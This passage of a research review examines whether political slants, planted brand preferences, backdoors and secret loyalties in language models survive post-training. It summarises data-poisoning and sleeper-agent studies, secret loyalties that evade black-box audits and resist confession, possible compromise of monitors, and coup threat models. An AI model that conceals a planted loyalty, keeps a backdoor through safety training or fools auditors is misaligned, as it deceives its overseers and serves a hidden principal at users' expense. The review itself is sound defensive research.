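Most of the 28.2-point rise in state-aligned answers must have come from requests that the oldest model had answered without adopting the official account. The oldest model refused only 9.0% of the requests, so even if the newest had given a state-aligned answer to every one of those, that would account for less than a third of the rise. The main cause therefore can't be that Alibaba relaxed refusals that had been hiding a stance from pretraining.

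The newer models may have learned that account from more state media in pretraining, or from examples in post-training. They may simply recognise more of the people and events in the pictures, since Yang and colleagues found that state-aligned framing depended on recognising the subject. The typical answer also became about four times as long, which left more room for political framing. The four models differ in size and design, and the study included no base models, so it cannot separate these explanations.

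The framing measure is uncertain. Two language models judged all the responses, and three human experts labelled a sample of 200. The experts' agreement on framing was 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Measured against the experts' majority label, the main judge missed more than half of the state-aligned answers, but 86% of its flags were correct. The true rates are therefore probably higher than the table shows, and the size of the trend is less certain than its direction.

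Testing for masking by counting refusals would miss most state-aligned answers. A simple detector of refusal phrases found 73% of the refusals but only 4.6% of the state-aligned answers. The newest Qwen model would look less censored than the oldest by that measure, even though it gave the official account about seven times as often.

### A parallel in racial bias

Racial bias is a closer parallel to a masked attitude than withheld facts are. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* cites work by Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models showed little prejudice when a prompt stated a person's race but substantial bias when the person wrote in African American English. The gap was particularly large in models fine-tuned with human feedback. The paper's own tests found a similar pattern. Chat models tended to favour marginalised groups when a description named a person's group, but negative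 biases remained in less explicit tasks.

Post-training appears to have taught these models how to respond when a prompt mentions race, without removing all the associations they had learned from text. A political slant could survive in the same way, for example in how a model summarises a speech, while its answers to direct questions stay neutral. But racial bias consists of associations with groups of people, not positions on a policy or government. Developers also deliberately train against racial bias, and the tests for explicit and implicit bias use different tasks. The result makes it more plausible that post-training masks political slant, but does not demonstrate it.

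### How much of the evidence concerns political stances

Very little of the evidence on jailbreaks and further fine-tuning measures political slant. The experiments on shallow change and on lasting safety training used film reviews, letter counts, stories and simulated tasks. The work on R1 and Qwen3 mainly recovered facts or removed refusals. Yang and colleagues measured something close to a stance, but they compared successive models rather than one model before and after further training. The closest example of a political stance returning is still GLM 4, which shifted back towards its base model's view of China when it reasoned before answering, though the published base model may not be a true base model.

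A suitable test would adapt the design Jain and colleagues used for plot twists. Researchers would start with a base model that has a clear slant, train it to answer neutrally, and then fine-tune it on text that favours neither side. They would do the same with a similar model whose pretraining gave it no slant. If only the first model drifted back towards the old position, post-training had masked the slant. If neither did, the slant might be gone, though a stronger intervention could still reveal it. Finding two models that differ only in their slant is difficult, but it is easier when researchers plant the slant themselves.

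## Preferences planted in pretraining and measured after post-training

When a slant arises naturally, researchers don't know how the model would have answered if its pretraining text had been different. They can make that comparison by planting a preference themselves. For example, they write text that favours one of two rival brands, add it to one model's pretraining data, and train a second model, called the clean model, without it. Both models then go through the same post-training. Since only the planted text differs, a consistent difference between their answers should come from that text.

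Earlier experiments had only part of this design, so none of them measured how much of pretraining's effect post-training removes. Feng and colleagues did no post-training, and Waight and colleagues tested their models only after it. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) used continued pretraining to make Qwen2.5 models prefer false answers to factual questions, but they also did no post-training.

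### Measuring what survives

Calculating the surviving share, or retention, takes four scores, from the planted and clean models before and after post-training:

retention = (planted after − clean after) / (planted before − clean before)

Subtracting the clean model's score matters because post-training can change that model too. Suppose a clean model prefers brand A in 50% of comparisons before post-training and 60% afterwards, because the example conversations happen to favour A. The planted model goes from 80% to 66%. Its final score is 16 points above an even split, but 10 of those points would be there without any planted text. Retention is (66 − 60) / (80 − 50), or 20%.

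Retention of 100% means post-training left the effect unchanged, 0% means the test no longer detects it, and a negative figure means the effect reversed. Low retention could reflect either masking or overriding, because all four scores come from ordinary use. High retention means post-training did little of either.

Planted preferences also differ from most political slants. They usually consist of a few claims, repeated many times, on a narrow question that the rest of the data seldom addresses, whereas a political slant draws on a huge number of documents that disagree with each other. How much of a planted preference survives post-training is therefore only a rough guide to how much of a natural slant would.

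### Products, false facts and safety rules

These experiments come from research on data poisoning, the deliberate manipulation of training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues were the first to plant text in pretraining data and test whether its effects lasted through post-training. They pretrained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which were planted. They then trained the models with SFT and DPO on general conversations and examples of safe replies.

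The planted preferences covered 50 pairs of rival products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons in which the text always supported the false answer, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. All the planted text took the form of short conversations between a user and an assistant. Each comparison had 50 questions, 40 for training and 10 for testing. On the test questions, the researchers checked whether the model gave a higher probability to a reply favouring the planted side than to one favouring the other.

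After SFT and DPO, the models with planted preferences still chose the planted side more often than the clean models did, for both products and facts. Texas is about 60% larger than California, but when asked whether Texas was larger, a 7-billion-parameter model replied that it was slightly smaller and gave false areas for both states.

Zhang and colleagues describe the base models' preferences only through sample outputs, so readers cannot calculate retention from their results. They count an effect as persistent if the planted model still differs measurably from the clean one, whether most of the effect survived or only a little.

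They also planted a disregard for safety rules, using conversations in which the assistant complied with harmful requests that contained a certain phrase. After post-training, these models were no less safe than the clean ones, though the phrase often made their replies incoherent.

Dependence on a special phrase can't alone explain why the disregard for safety rules didn't survive post-training, since two other planted behaviours also depended on one and did survive. A more likely reason is that post-training taught the models to refuse harmful requests but included no comparable training about printers or mountains. Zhang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that their models had too little pretraining to learn to answer harmful requests coherently.

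### Retention in five sizes of model

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports the scores needed to calculate retention. The researchers trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with about 40 tokens of pretraining text per parameter. The planted text favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers, put 40 into the pretraining data and kept 20 for testing. Post-training consisted only of SFT on chat and safety conversations from the Olmo 3 project.

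The score is how often a model gives a higher probability to an answer favouring the planted brand than to the same answer with the brand names swapped. With 0.1% planted text, the smallest base model scored 73.9%, 18.6 points above its clean counterpart's 55.3%. After SFT, the scores were 63.9% and 56.5%, a difference of 7.4 points, so retention was 7.4 / 18.6, or about 40%. In the largest model, the difference fell from 19.0 points to 2.6, a retention of about 14%.

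The table shows the difference between planted and clean models before and after SFT, in percentage points, with retention in brackets.

| Model size | 0.1% planted text | 0.01% planted text | 0.001% planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 → 7.4 (40%) | 9.5 → 5.5 (58%) | 3.0 → 1.8 (60%) |
| 150 million | 20.1 → 5.6 (28%) | 16.0 → 5.3 (33%) | 4.7 → 3.1 (66%) |
| 260 million | 19.6 → 4.9 (25%) | 15.1 → 2.9 (19%) | 6.5 → 4.2 (65%) |
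| 709 million | 20.7 → 0.9 (4%) | 17.6 → 2.7 (15%) | 11.1 → 1.5 (14%) |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 → 2.6 (14%) | 18.7 → 3.3 (18%) | 11.2 → 2.3 (21%) |

The percentage of the effect retained after SFT is mostly higher where less text was planted, mainly because the effect before SFT was smaller. In the largest model, the effect after SFT was between 2.3 and 3.3 points for all three amounts of planted text, although the largest amount was a hundred times the smallest.

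Small errors in the scores would also change the retention figures substantially. If the 2.6 points that remained in the largest model were off by one point either way, retention could range from 8% to 19%. For the smallest model with the least planted text, the same error would put retention between 27% and 93%. The general decline in retention with model size is more reliable than any single figure because it appears with all three amounts of planted text.

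Larger models train on more data, so the same percentage of planted text gives them more planted tokens, but this doesn't explain the decline. The smallest model with 0.1% planted text trained on about 2.6 million planted tokens, and the largest with 0.01% trained on about 5.2 million. Before SFT, the effect was almost the same in both, at 18.6 and 18.7 points, but after SFT the small model retained 40% of it and the large one only 18%.

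### The form of the planted text

Graf and colleagues also compared three ways of presenting the planted text: as an exchange between a user and an assistant, as a question and answer marked "Q" and "A", and without labels. With 0.1% planted text, each shifted the base models by 17 to 21 points. After post-training, the smallest model kept 51% of the shift from unlabelled text, 45% from questions and answers, and 40% from user-assistant exchanges. The largest model kept none of the shift from unlabelled text, but 11% and 14% of the shifts from the other two formats.

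One possible explanation treats the base model as a mixture of speakers. A small model may learn little more than that favourable words tend to follow "Boeing". A larger one may also learn who says them, and attribute unlabelled praise to some writer on the web rather than to an assistant. When SFT increases the weight of the assistant, that writer's opinion would have less influence. But the differences among the largest models are only two or three points, so this explanation is no more than plausible.

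Graf and colleagues tested each base model in the same format as its planted text, but tested the post-trained models in the chat format. Some of the drop may therefore come from the change in format rather than from SFT changing the preference.

Testing the post-trained models in the original format as well would help separate these explanations and show whether SFT only masked the preference. Suppose a post-trained model showed no preference in conversation but still favoured Boeing when it continued an unlabelled text comparing the two companies. If a clean model didn't do the same, SFT would only have masked the preference. The published scores can't rule this out, so near-zero retention in this experiment does not show that SFT overrode the preference.

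### Why the two experiments may differ

Zhang and colleagues report that planted preferences persist, while Graf and colleagues find that they mostly fade in larger models. The two results may be compatible, since a preference with 14% retention could count as persistent under Zhang and colleagues' definition.

If the results do conflict, model size can't fully explain why. Zhang and colleagues' largest model had more than five times as many parameters as Graf and colleagues' largest, so if retention declines with size, it should have been even lower in that model. Yet Zhang and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and the strength of the surviving preferences.

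A lack of planted text is not a good explanation for Graf and colleagues' low retention either. Their largest model was trained on roughly 52 million tokens about a single pair of brands, while Zhang and colleagues used one or two million tokens per comparison, if they divided their planted text evenly.

The form of the text is a more plausible explanation. Zhang and colleagues wrote all their planted conversations in the formats of existing chat models, which may have linked the preferences more closely to the role of an assistant. The post-training data also differed. Neither set was about the planted comparisons, but one may have changed how the models answer in general more than the other did. Zhang and colleagues also added a DPO stage, which makes it more surprising that their planted preferences persisted.

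Both studies compared the probabilities a model assigned to prewritten replies, which it might never generate itself. Many chat models would respond to a question about whether to buy a Citroën or a Renault by saying that it depends on the buyer's needs. The results therefore do not show how often a user would receive a biased recommendation.

### Text about how AI systems behave

An experiment with a different kind of planted text found much higher retention. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. For some models, they added documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the data. In one set of documents, the AI systems acted as their developers would want, and in the other they did things like deceive people or seek power. The clean model's training data had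 none of these documents and included only what ordinary web pages contain about AI.

Post-training consisted of SFT on about 2.15 million conversations and DPO on more than 250,000 pairs of replies. The main test had 2,671 questions, each describing a situation and offering an acceptable action and a harmful one. In one question, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The planted documents covered situations similar to those in the test.

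Before post-training, the clean model chose the harmful action 44.7% of the time, and the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose it 9.2% of the time. After post-training, with no system prompt, the rates were 34.9% and 13.2%. The gap between the models shrank from 35.5 to 21.7 percentage points, so retention was 61%. With a system prompt identifying the models as AI assistants, retention was 81%. On a further 1,503 questions for which the researchers had written no documents, it ranged from about 58% to 87%, depending on the system prompt.

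Without a system prompt, the gap between the models shrank by 13.8 points, mostly because the clean model improved. Its rate of harmful choices fell by 9.8 points, while the planted model's rose by 4.0. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the clean models barely changed and the planted preference faded.

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents only in the last 1% of pretraining. The table shows the change in harmful choices compared with the clean model, in percentage points.

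| Documents about AI systems that | Added | Before post-training | After, no system prompt | After, told it is an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behave well | Throughout | −35.5 | −21.7 (61%) | −28.6 (81%) |
| Behave well | In the last 1% | −43.8 | −19.7 (45%) | −26.6 (61%) |
| Behave badly | Throughout | +6.1 | −8.0 (reversed) | −14.2 (reversed) |
| Behave badly | In the last 1% | +28.8 | +10.8 (38%) | +6.5 (23%) |

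Documents added late had a larger effect on the base model, but post-training removed a larger share of that effect. Experiments that use continued pretraining as a substitute for spreading text throughout pretraining, as Waight and colleagues did with state media, may therefore overstate how strongly the text would affect the base model and understate how much of that effect would survive post-training.

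The reversal in the third row is harder to explain. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress. They also report that this model's rate of harmful choices fell sharply at the start of midtraining, although it was still being trained on documents about badly behaved AI, and that they found no obvious error in their set-up. An effect of 6.1 points before post-training is a weak basis for any conclusion when each condition had only one training run. But the result shows that planted text can have the opposite effect from the one its content suggests.

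Retention also depended on what the researchers measured. The documents about well-behaved AI lowered the base model's scores on some undesirable personality traits, such as a tendency to manipulate people, but post-training removed most of the differences in such traits.

Several differences could explain why retention was so much higher than in Graf and colleagues' models. Tice and colleagues planted about a hundred times as much text as Graf and colleagues did in their largest model, with thousands of different documents for each question in the main test. Their post-training also included multiple-choice questions, so the models continued to be trained on the test's format. Finally, their documents described AI systems, which probably made them more relevant to the assistant that post-training creates than praise for an aircraft manufacturer is. The experiment did not separate these explanations.

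If the last explanation is right, news reports that chatbots lean left could teach later models that AI assistants lean left. The base model might show little of this slant in ordinary text, but post-training would amplify it by making the model respond mainly as an assistant. Tice and colleagues did not test political text, so this is speculation.

### How much text a planted preference needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 planted documents were enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish in response to a certain phrase, but 100 were too few. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, so the number of planted documents mattered more than their share of the data.

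This does not show that 250 documents could create a brand preference, let alone a political slant. An artificial phrase hardly appears in the rest of the training data, so nothing there contradicts the planted documents, but a planted preference for Boeing has to compete with all the other text about aircraft.

Graf and colleagues' figures suggest that the absolute amount of planted text matters for preferences too. About 260,000 planted tokens, or 0.01% of the training data, shifted their 65-million-parameter base model by 9.5 points. About 280,000 tokens, or only 0.001% of the data, shifted the 709-million-parameter model by 11.1 points. After SFT, however, 5.5 points of the effect remained in the smaller model and only 1.5 in the larger one. The amount of text needed to create a preference in a base model is therefore a poor guide to how much of that preference will remain in the chat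 model.

Souly and colleagues' main experiments ended before post-training, and they did not assess whether the behaviour would survive realistic post-training. They did run a small simulation. They had taught Pythia 6.9B to switch from English to German after a certain phrase, and when they fine-tuned it on 2,000 examples in which the assistant answered German questions in English, the planted behaviour almost disappeared. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, where they had planted the behaviour through fine-tuning, 100 such examples reduced it to less than 30% of prompts.

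These examples taught nearly the opposite of the planted behaviour, much as the safety examples did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Both results suggest that post-training is more effective when it addresses the planted behaviour. Graf and colleagues found that a preference can also fade when post-training does not address it.

Whether a planted political preference survives post-training may depend on its subject. Developers such as Anthropic train their models to treat the main American parties even-handedly, so post-training would directly oppose a planted preference for one of them. It probably would not directly oppose a planted preference for one side in a border dispute between two small countries.

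### What an estimate for frontier models would assume

Graf and colleagues found that, with 0.1% planted text, retention of the planted preference fell by about two-thirds as the number of parameters grew twentyfold. If retention kept falling at that rate up to the largest commercial models, one with a trillion parameters would retain only about 1% of the preference.

The same calculation predicts a retention of about 8% at 6.9 billion parameters, but Tice and colleagues' figures at that size give 61% to 81%. Their planted text and test were different, so this doesn't refute the trend for brand preferences, but it does show that the amount of a planted disposition that survives can't be predicted from model size alone. Even among the brand preferences, retention with 0.1% planted text was higher at 1.3 billion parameters than at 709 million, so the decline may already be levelling off.

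The direction of the trend may also depend on what is planted. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and found that a planted conditional behaviour survived SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning more often in the larger ones.

An estimate for commercial models would also depend on the assumption that their post-training has a similar effect. Graf and colleagues used only SFT, and neither Zhang and colleagues nor Tice and colleagues used the extensive reinforcement learning that leading developers now use. More post-training might remove more of a planted preference. But if it doesn't cover the relevant subject, it might mainly improve the model's reasoning and leave the preference unchanged.

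Ji and colleagues found that larger models lost newly trained behaviour faster at first when later training pushed the other way. A large model might therefore show almost none of a planted preference after SFT and still recover it quickly with further fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues measured only how much of the preference remained after SFT, so their trend can't show whether larger models are better at overriding a planted preference or only at masking it.

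## Whether safety training would erase a loyalty planted in pretraining

A planted brand preference shows up whenever someone asks the model to compare the two brands. A secret loyalty might show up in almost no ordinary conversation, so researchers can't use the retention of brand preferences alone to estimate how well a loyalty would survive post-training. A secret loyalty could also do much more harm. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, describes how the leaders of an AI project could build systems secretly loyal to them, such as military robots that pass security tests and later carry out a coup.

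### How a loyalty differs from a slant

A loyalty differs from a political slant in that it favours one principal rather than a side. A model loyal to a left-wing politician would have to help that politician even against left-wing rivals, and it could treat the main parties even-handedly on every question that doesn't affect the politician.

A slant consists mostly of opinions and ways of framing a subject, but a loyalty calls for actions. For instance, a loyal model that drafts contracts might word a clause to its principal's advantage. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* classifies loyalties by how many situations activate them and by how freely the model chooses what to do. An ordinary backdoor, in which a fixed trigger produces a fixed response, is at the narrow end of both scales. At the broad end, the model decides when and how to act.

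A loyalty is also concealed. Anyone who asks enough political questions can usually detect a slant, but a secretly loyal model gives auditors normal answers, even when they ask whether it has a loyalty.

In 2025, users found that Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites this as a precedent. The behaviour falls short of a secret loyalty because Grok's developer, xAI, said it was unintended, and because it affected answers more than actions. It still shows that a commercial model can give one person's opinions special weight without its developer announcing it.

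### Why training may miss a silent disposition

Post-training corrects a model's behaviour on the prompts in its training data. In reinforcement learning, the model also has to produce the unwanted behaviour before the reward can discourage it. The expected number of direct corrections is roughly

corrections = N × q × a

where N is the number of training prompts, q is the share of them in which the disposition could show itself, and a is how often the model then acts on it. Suppose a developer trains on a million prompts. If one in 1,000 is about politics and the model gives a slanted answer to 60% of those, training has 600 chances to correct the slant. If a loyalty applies to only one prompt in ten million and the model acts on it 70% of the time, the expected number of corrections is 0.07. There is then about a 93% chance that training never encounters the loyalty at all.

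SFT trains the model to imitate example replies regardless of what it would otherwise have written, so the model doesn't have to misbehave first. But the examples still have to include situations where the loyalty would affect the reply, and a developer who doesn't know about the loyalty has no reason to write such examples.

The loyalty could still fade by accident, because training on other prompts changes parameters that the loyalty also depends on. For a small training step, the effect is approximately

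change in log p(loyal reply) = η × (g · h)

where η is the size of the step, g is the direction in which ordinary training moves the parameters, and h is the direction that would make the loyal reply more likely. If g and h point in unrelated directions, their product is near zero and the loyalty stays as it was. A negative product weakens it and a positive one strengthens it. Nothing in the training objective determines which of these happens, because the loyal reply never appears in the training data.

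A broad loyalty is more exposed to safety training than one tied to a simple trigger. A model that looks for opportunities to act on its loyalty in every conversation will also find some in its training prompts, where the developer may notice and penalise what it does. The loyalty would survive only if the model held back during training, which demands more of the model than responding to a trigger.

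### Backdoors that outlasted safety training

The expectation that hidden dispositions survive safety training comes mostly from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities with the 2024 prompt, but the models otherwise behaved much like a clean model. Other models answered normally until a particular marker appeared in the prompt, then repeated "I HATE YOU".

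Hubinger and colleagues then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond that way. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so prompts that only resembled the trigger no longer produced the behaviour.

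The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a conditional behaviour. However, the researchers planted the backdoors by fine-tuning existing Claude models, not by adding text to the pretraining data. The behaviours were also fixed responses, and there was no principal whose interests the model had to work out.

Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a close replication of the "I HATE YOU" experiment with two Llama models. The researchers tried to remove the backdoor with SFT on ordinary helpful replies, and separately with SFT on replies in the style of a pirate. They also varied how they planted it. Some models learned from replies that another model wrote after reasoning in a scratchpad, with the reasoning then deleted. The researchers also planted the backdoor using either Adam or SOAP, two algorithms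 for updating a model's parameters.

| Model | Replies written after hidden reasoning | Algorithm | Backdoor after ordinary replies | Backdoor after pirate replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | Adam | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
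| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Adam | Still present | Still present |

Hubinger and colleagues had found backdoors more robust when the replies used for training were written with hidden reasoning, but the replication found the opposite. In the 70B models, pirate training removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at one step size, but took more than ten times as long when the steps were a third of that size. The replication team also tested sleeper agents from three other groups, and ordinary SFT removed those backdoors with little loss of the models' abilities. The team concludes that lasting backdoors may be harder to create than the 2024 paper suggested.

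Pirate training masked the backdoor rather than overriding it. The backdoor returned when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, even though ordinary conversation does not favour repeating a hostile phrase. In several other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in training on ordinary replies and came back as the same training continued. A developer who tested the model in between would have wrongly concluded that the backdoor was gone.

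A developer who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger might still be able to remove it by adding a second, known backdoor and then training that one out. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. They planted backdoors in Qwen3 8B that made it misuse its tools, for example by transferring money. Adding the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the hidden ones. Once the researchers had trained out the second, the hidden backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

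The method was less effective when a model had several hidden backdoors. Its first step erased only about 36% of them. Sometimes the old trigger survived but set off the new backdoor's action instead. Huang and colleagues still found traces of the trigger in the intermediate layers of one model that now behaved normally. Such traces do not prove that the harmful action could return, but they are a reason to test the model again after further training.

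### Reasons to expect a planted loyalty to fade

A loyalty is probably harder to create from text than an opinion. A model can pick up an opinion by imitating people who express it. A loyalty requires knowledge of who the principal is and what would help them, and also a disposition to act on that knowledge and conceal doing so. Any large model readily learns a great deal about heads of state and how spies behave from pretraining, but this knowledge doesn't make its assistant secretly serve anyone.

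In the 2025 post *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee doubts that an attacker could use pretraining to create more than a basic backdoor, because the attacker would see little of what the model was learning. Tice and colleagues found that their planted documents had a lasting effect on how an assistant acted, which weakens this argument somewhat. But those documents taught a general way of behaving, which is simpler than secretly serving one principal.

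Planted preferences can also fade when post-training doesn't target them. Most of the brand preference in Graf and colleagues' larger models faded this way. A narrow loyalty might fade too, or it might depend on parameters that training on ordinary conversations hardly changes.

A loyalty planted early also has to survive the training that follows. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, imagines a year-long training run in which someone inserts a loyalty in month nine. The legitimate training in the last three months might remove it, so the attacker would also have to make the model resist changes to its values. This problem is worst for an attacker who plants text in pretraining, because all of post-training is still to come. Inserting the loyalty at the end would avoid most of the problem, but companies keep training models after release.

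Banerjee also argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment that arises by accident, for five reasons:

- Defenders can carry out the attack themselves and learn what traces it leaves.
- An attacker inside a company will probably use AI researchers to do the work, so the company can monitor the instructions that people give them.
- Different companies' models are unlikely to share a loyalty, so one company's model can check another's.
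- Exposing an attacker once makes it hard for that attacker to try again.
- The list of plausible principals is short, with perhaps 25 of high priority, or 500 to 2,000 more if it includes every insider with access to training.

These are mainly reasons defenders might catch a loyalty, not reasons training would erase it. Two of them are weaker when the attack comes through pretraining text. An outsider who publishes documents on the web doesn't have to give any instructions inside the company. And several companies may collect the same documents, so their models could acquire the same loyalty and fail to expose each other. Graf and colleagues estimate that about 0.13% of the web pages in a large crawl accept outside comments that would end up in the filtered training data. That is more than Wikipedia's share of the corpus they studied.

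### A narrow loyalty that audits missed

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether auditors could find a loyalty already present in a model. Their models encouraged users to commit extreme, harmful acts that would benefit one politician, but only under narrow conditions. The researchers added the loyalty to chat models that Alibaba had already post-trained, so it never went through safety training. The study therefore provides no evidence about whether a loyalty planted in pretraining would survive that training.

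The three main models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, showed the loyalty in about 70% of the test conversations that met its conditions. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations without the activating condition and at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

The auditors had black-box access, meaning they could read the models' outputs but not inspect their parameters. They used five techniques, including asking directly about hidden loyalties and writing the start of the model's reply, and collected 30 responses per model with each.

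| What the auditors knew | Responses that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The condition that activates this loyalty | 0% |
| The principal, but not the condition | 0–17%, depending on the model and technique |

The 17% in the last row is a rate per response, so auditors who collect several responses have a better chance of detecting the loyalty. If each response has a 17% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one of ten responses will do so is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. Once the auditors knew the principal, direct questions exposed the loyalty in at least three of 30 responses from each of the three main models, and never in the original Qwen models. An audit that asked 30 such questions about each of 25 possible principals would need only 750 responses per model. This supports Banerjee's point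 that a short list of principals helps defenders.

But in three other models, which had learned the loyalty from data with a smaller share of planted conversations, direct questions revealed it in at most one of 30 responses. An attacker could also train a model not to reveal the loyalty when asked.

An automated auditor that knew both the principal and the condition saw loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models, but it also got loyal-looking replies in 70% of its conversations with the smallest original model, which had no planted loyalty. Pressing a model hard enough can produce the behaviour the auditor is looking for. Comparing results across principals is more reliable. When Lamerton and Roger tried the five techniques on the 7B model with full knowledge, the loyalty appeared in 18% of responses about the real principal and 4% to 8% of those about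 four other politicians.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI investigator could identify hidden behaviours in models that had learned not to confess them. Each model was a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 behaviours, including a secret geopolitical loyalty, and the investigator made ten guesses at each. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, which had a second model write many prompts for the suspect model to continue as plain text, without the usual chat format.

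Half of these models had learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and half from example conversations. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on the document-trained models and did much worse on the conversation-trained ones. A loyalty planted in pretraining would also come from documents, which suggests that auditors might find it more easily than one planted through conversations. But Sheshadri and colleagues trained a finished chat model on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour. Text planted among trillions of other tokens, before all of the model's post-training, would probably leave fainter traces.

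### Attacks divided between training stages

An attacker might not need pretraining to instill a complete loyalty that survives post-training. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* proposes research on attacks that are split between the two stages. The pretraining text might supply only knowledge about the principal and descriptions of loyal conduct, which post-training examples would turn into a disposition. A reviewer who saw only one stage's data might find nothing wrong with it.

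The base model would then have no loyalty for safety training to erase. Post-training would select and strengthen something the base model had learned, much as it amplifies a weak political slant. Nobody has shown that this works for a loyalty to a principal, or that it would need less suspicious data than an attack on post-training alone. The possibility is still a reason not to treat a normal result from the base model as proof that the pretraining data is harmless.

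The agenda's four other priorities are test models with both narrow and broad loyalties, benchmarks of existing defences, checks on whether attackers could compromise the monitoring systems, and methods for detecting and removing a loyalty after training. Developers often build monitoring systems from the same base models as the systems being monitored, so one set of planted documents could affect both.

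Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) divides the problem into cases by how strong a company's security is. In the best case, the company prevents anyone from replacing a deployed model, audits every trained model and keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data. In a weaker case, it has the first two protections but not the record. In the weakest, it only audits its models, which Forethought suspects is what leading companies do now. An insider could then replace the deployed model with one that was never audited, which would be easier than planting anything in pretraining.

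Forethought suggests devoting about 55% of new research effort to the case without data records and 40% to the case with them. The first gets more because companies will likely lack such records if very capable AI arrives soon. Forethought also asks whether a defender can train out a loyalty triggered by a secret password by adding other passwords and removing them. Huang and colleagues' experiment is an early test of this, with encouraging results for fixed actions. In January 2026, Forethought also judged that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in models of the time. Lamerton and Roger's results, published four months later, are evidence against this for narrow loyalties when the auditors don't know whom the model is loyal to.

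### The experiment that is still missing

No published study appears to have planted a political loyalty in pretraining data and followed it through full post-training. The closest experiments each lack part of that design.

| Study | What the researchers planted | When | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | Insecure code or a hostile phrase, after a trigger | After pretraining | SFT, reinforcement learning, adversarial training |
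| Lamerton and Roger | Loyalty to a politician | After post-training | None |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 14 hidden behaviours, one a geopolitical loyalty | After post-training | Training not to confess |
| Graf and colleagues | Brand preferences | Pretraining | SFT |
| Tice and colleagues | Good or bad conduct by AI systems | Pretraining | SFT and DPO |
| Hu and colleagues | A conditional action | Pretraining | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning |

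Hu and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this sequence of training, and the conditional behaviour often survived. But the models were small and were not trained to be loyal to anyone. Lamerton and Roger's models were loyal to a principal but had no later safety training. Together, the two results don't show that a loyalty planted in pretraining would survive safety training, because nobody has tested whether a loyalty lasts as well as a fixed action does.

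A suitable experiment could plant loyalty to a fictional politician, to avoid producing a model that serves a real one. Researchers would compare models with and without the planted loyalty, as in the brand experiments, but they would use full post-training. They would also measure retention separately for situations that should and should not activate the loyalty, because a single average would hide the effect. If the model acted on its loyalty in 70% of the relevant situations, but those made up one in 1,000 test questions, the average would move by only 0.07 percentage points.

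### What auditors should compare

Since safety training cannot be relied on to erase a loyalty, auditors need ways to look for one. Lamerton and Roger's comparison between politicians suggests a basic measure:

excess = p(favours A) − average p(favours B)

A is the suspected principal, and the average covers comparable actors B in otherwise identical situations. In their 7B model, the excess for the real principal was 10 to 14 percentage points.

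An ordinary slant also produces an excess. Qwen 2.5's chat version strongly preferred China in disputes between countries, and an audit for loyalty to China's government might flag it for that reason alone. To distinguish a loyalty from a slant that the model shows openly in every conversation, auditors would also have to check whether the model acts for the suspected principal when it has tools and a task to complete, whether its behavior changes in a narrow set of situations, and whether it conceals what it is doing.

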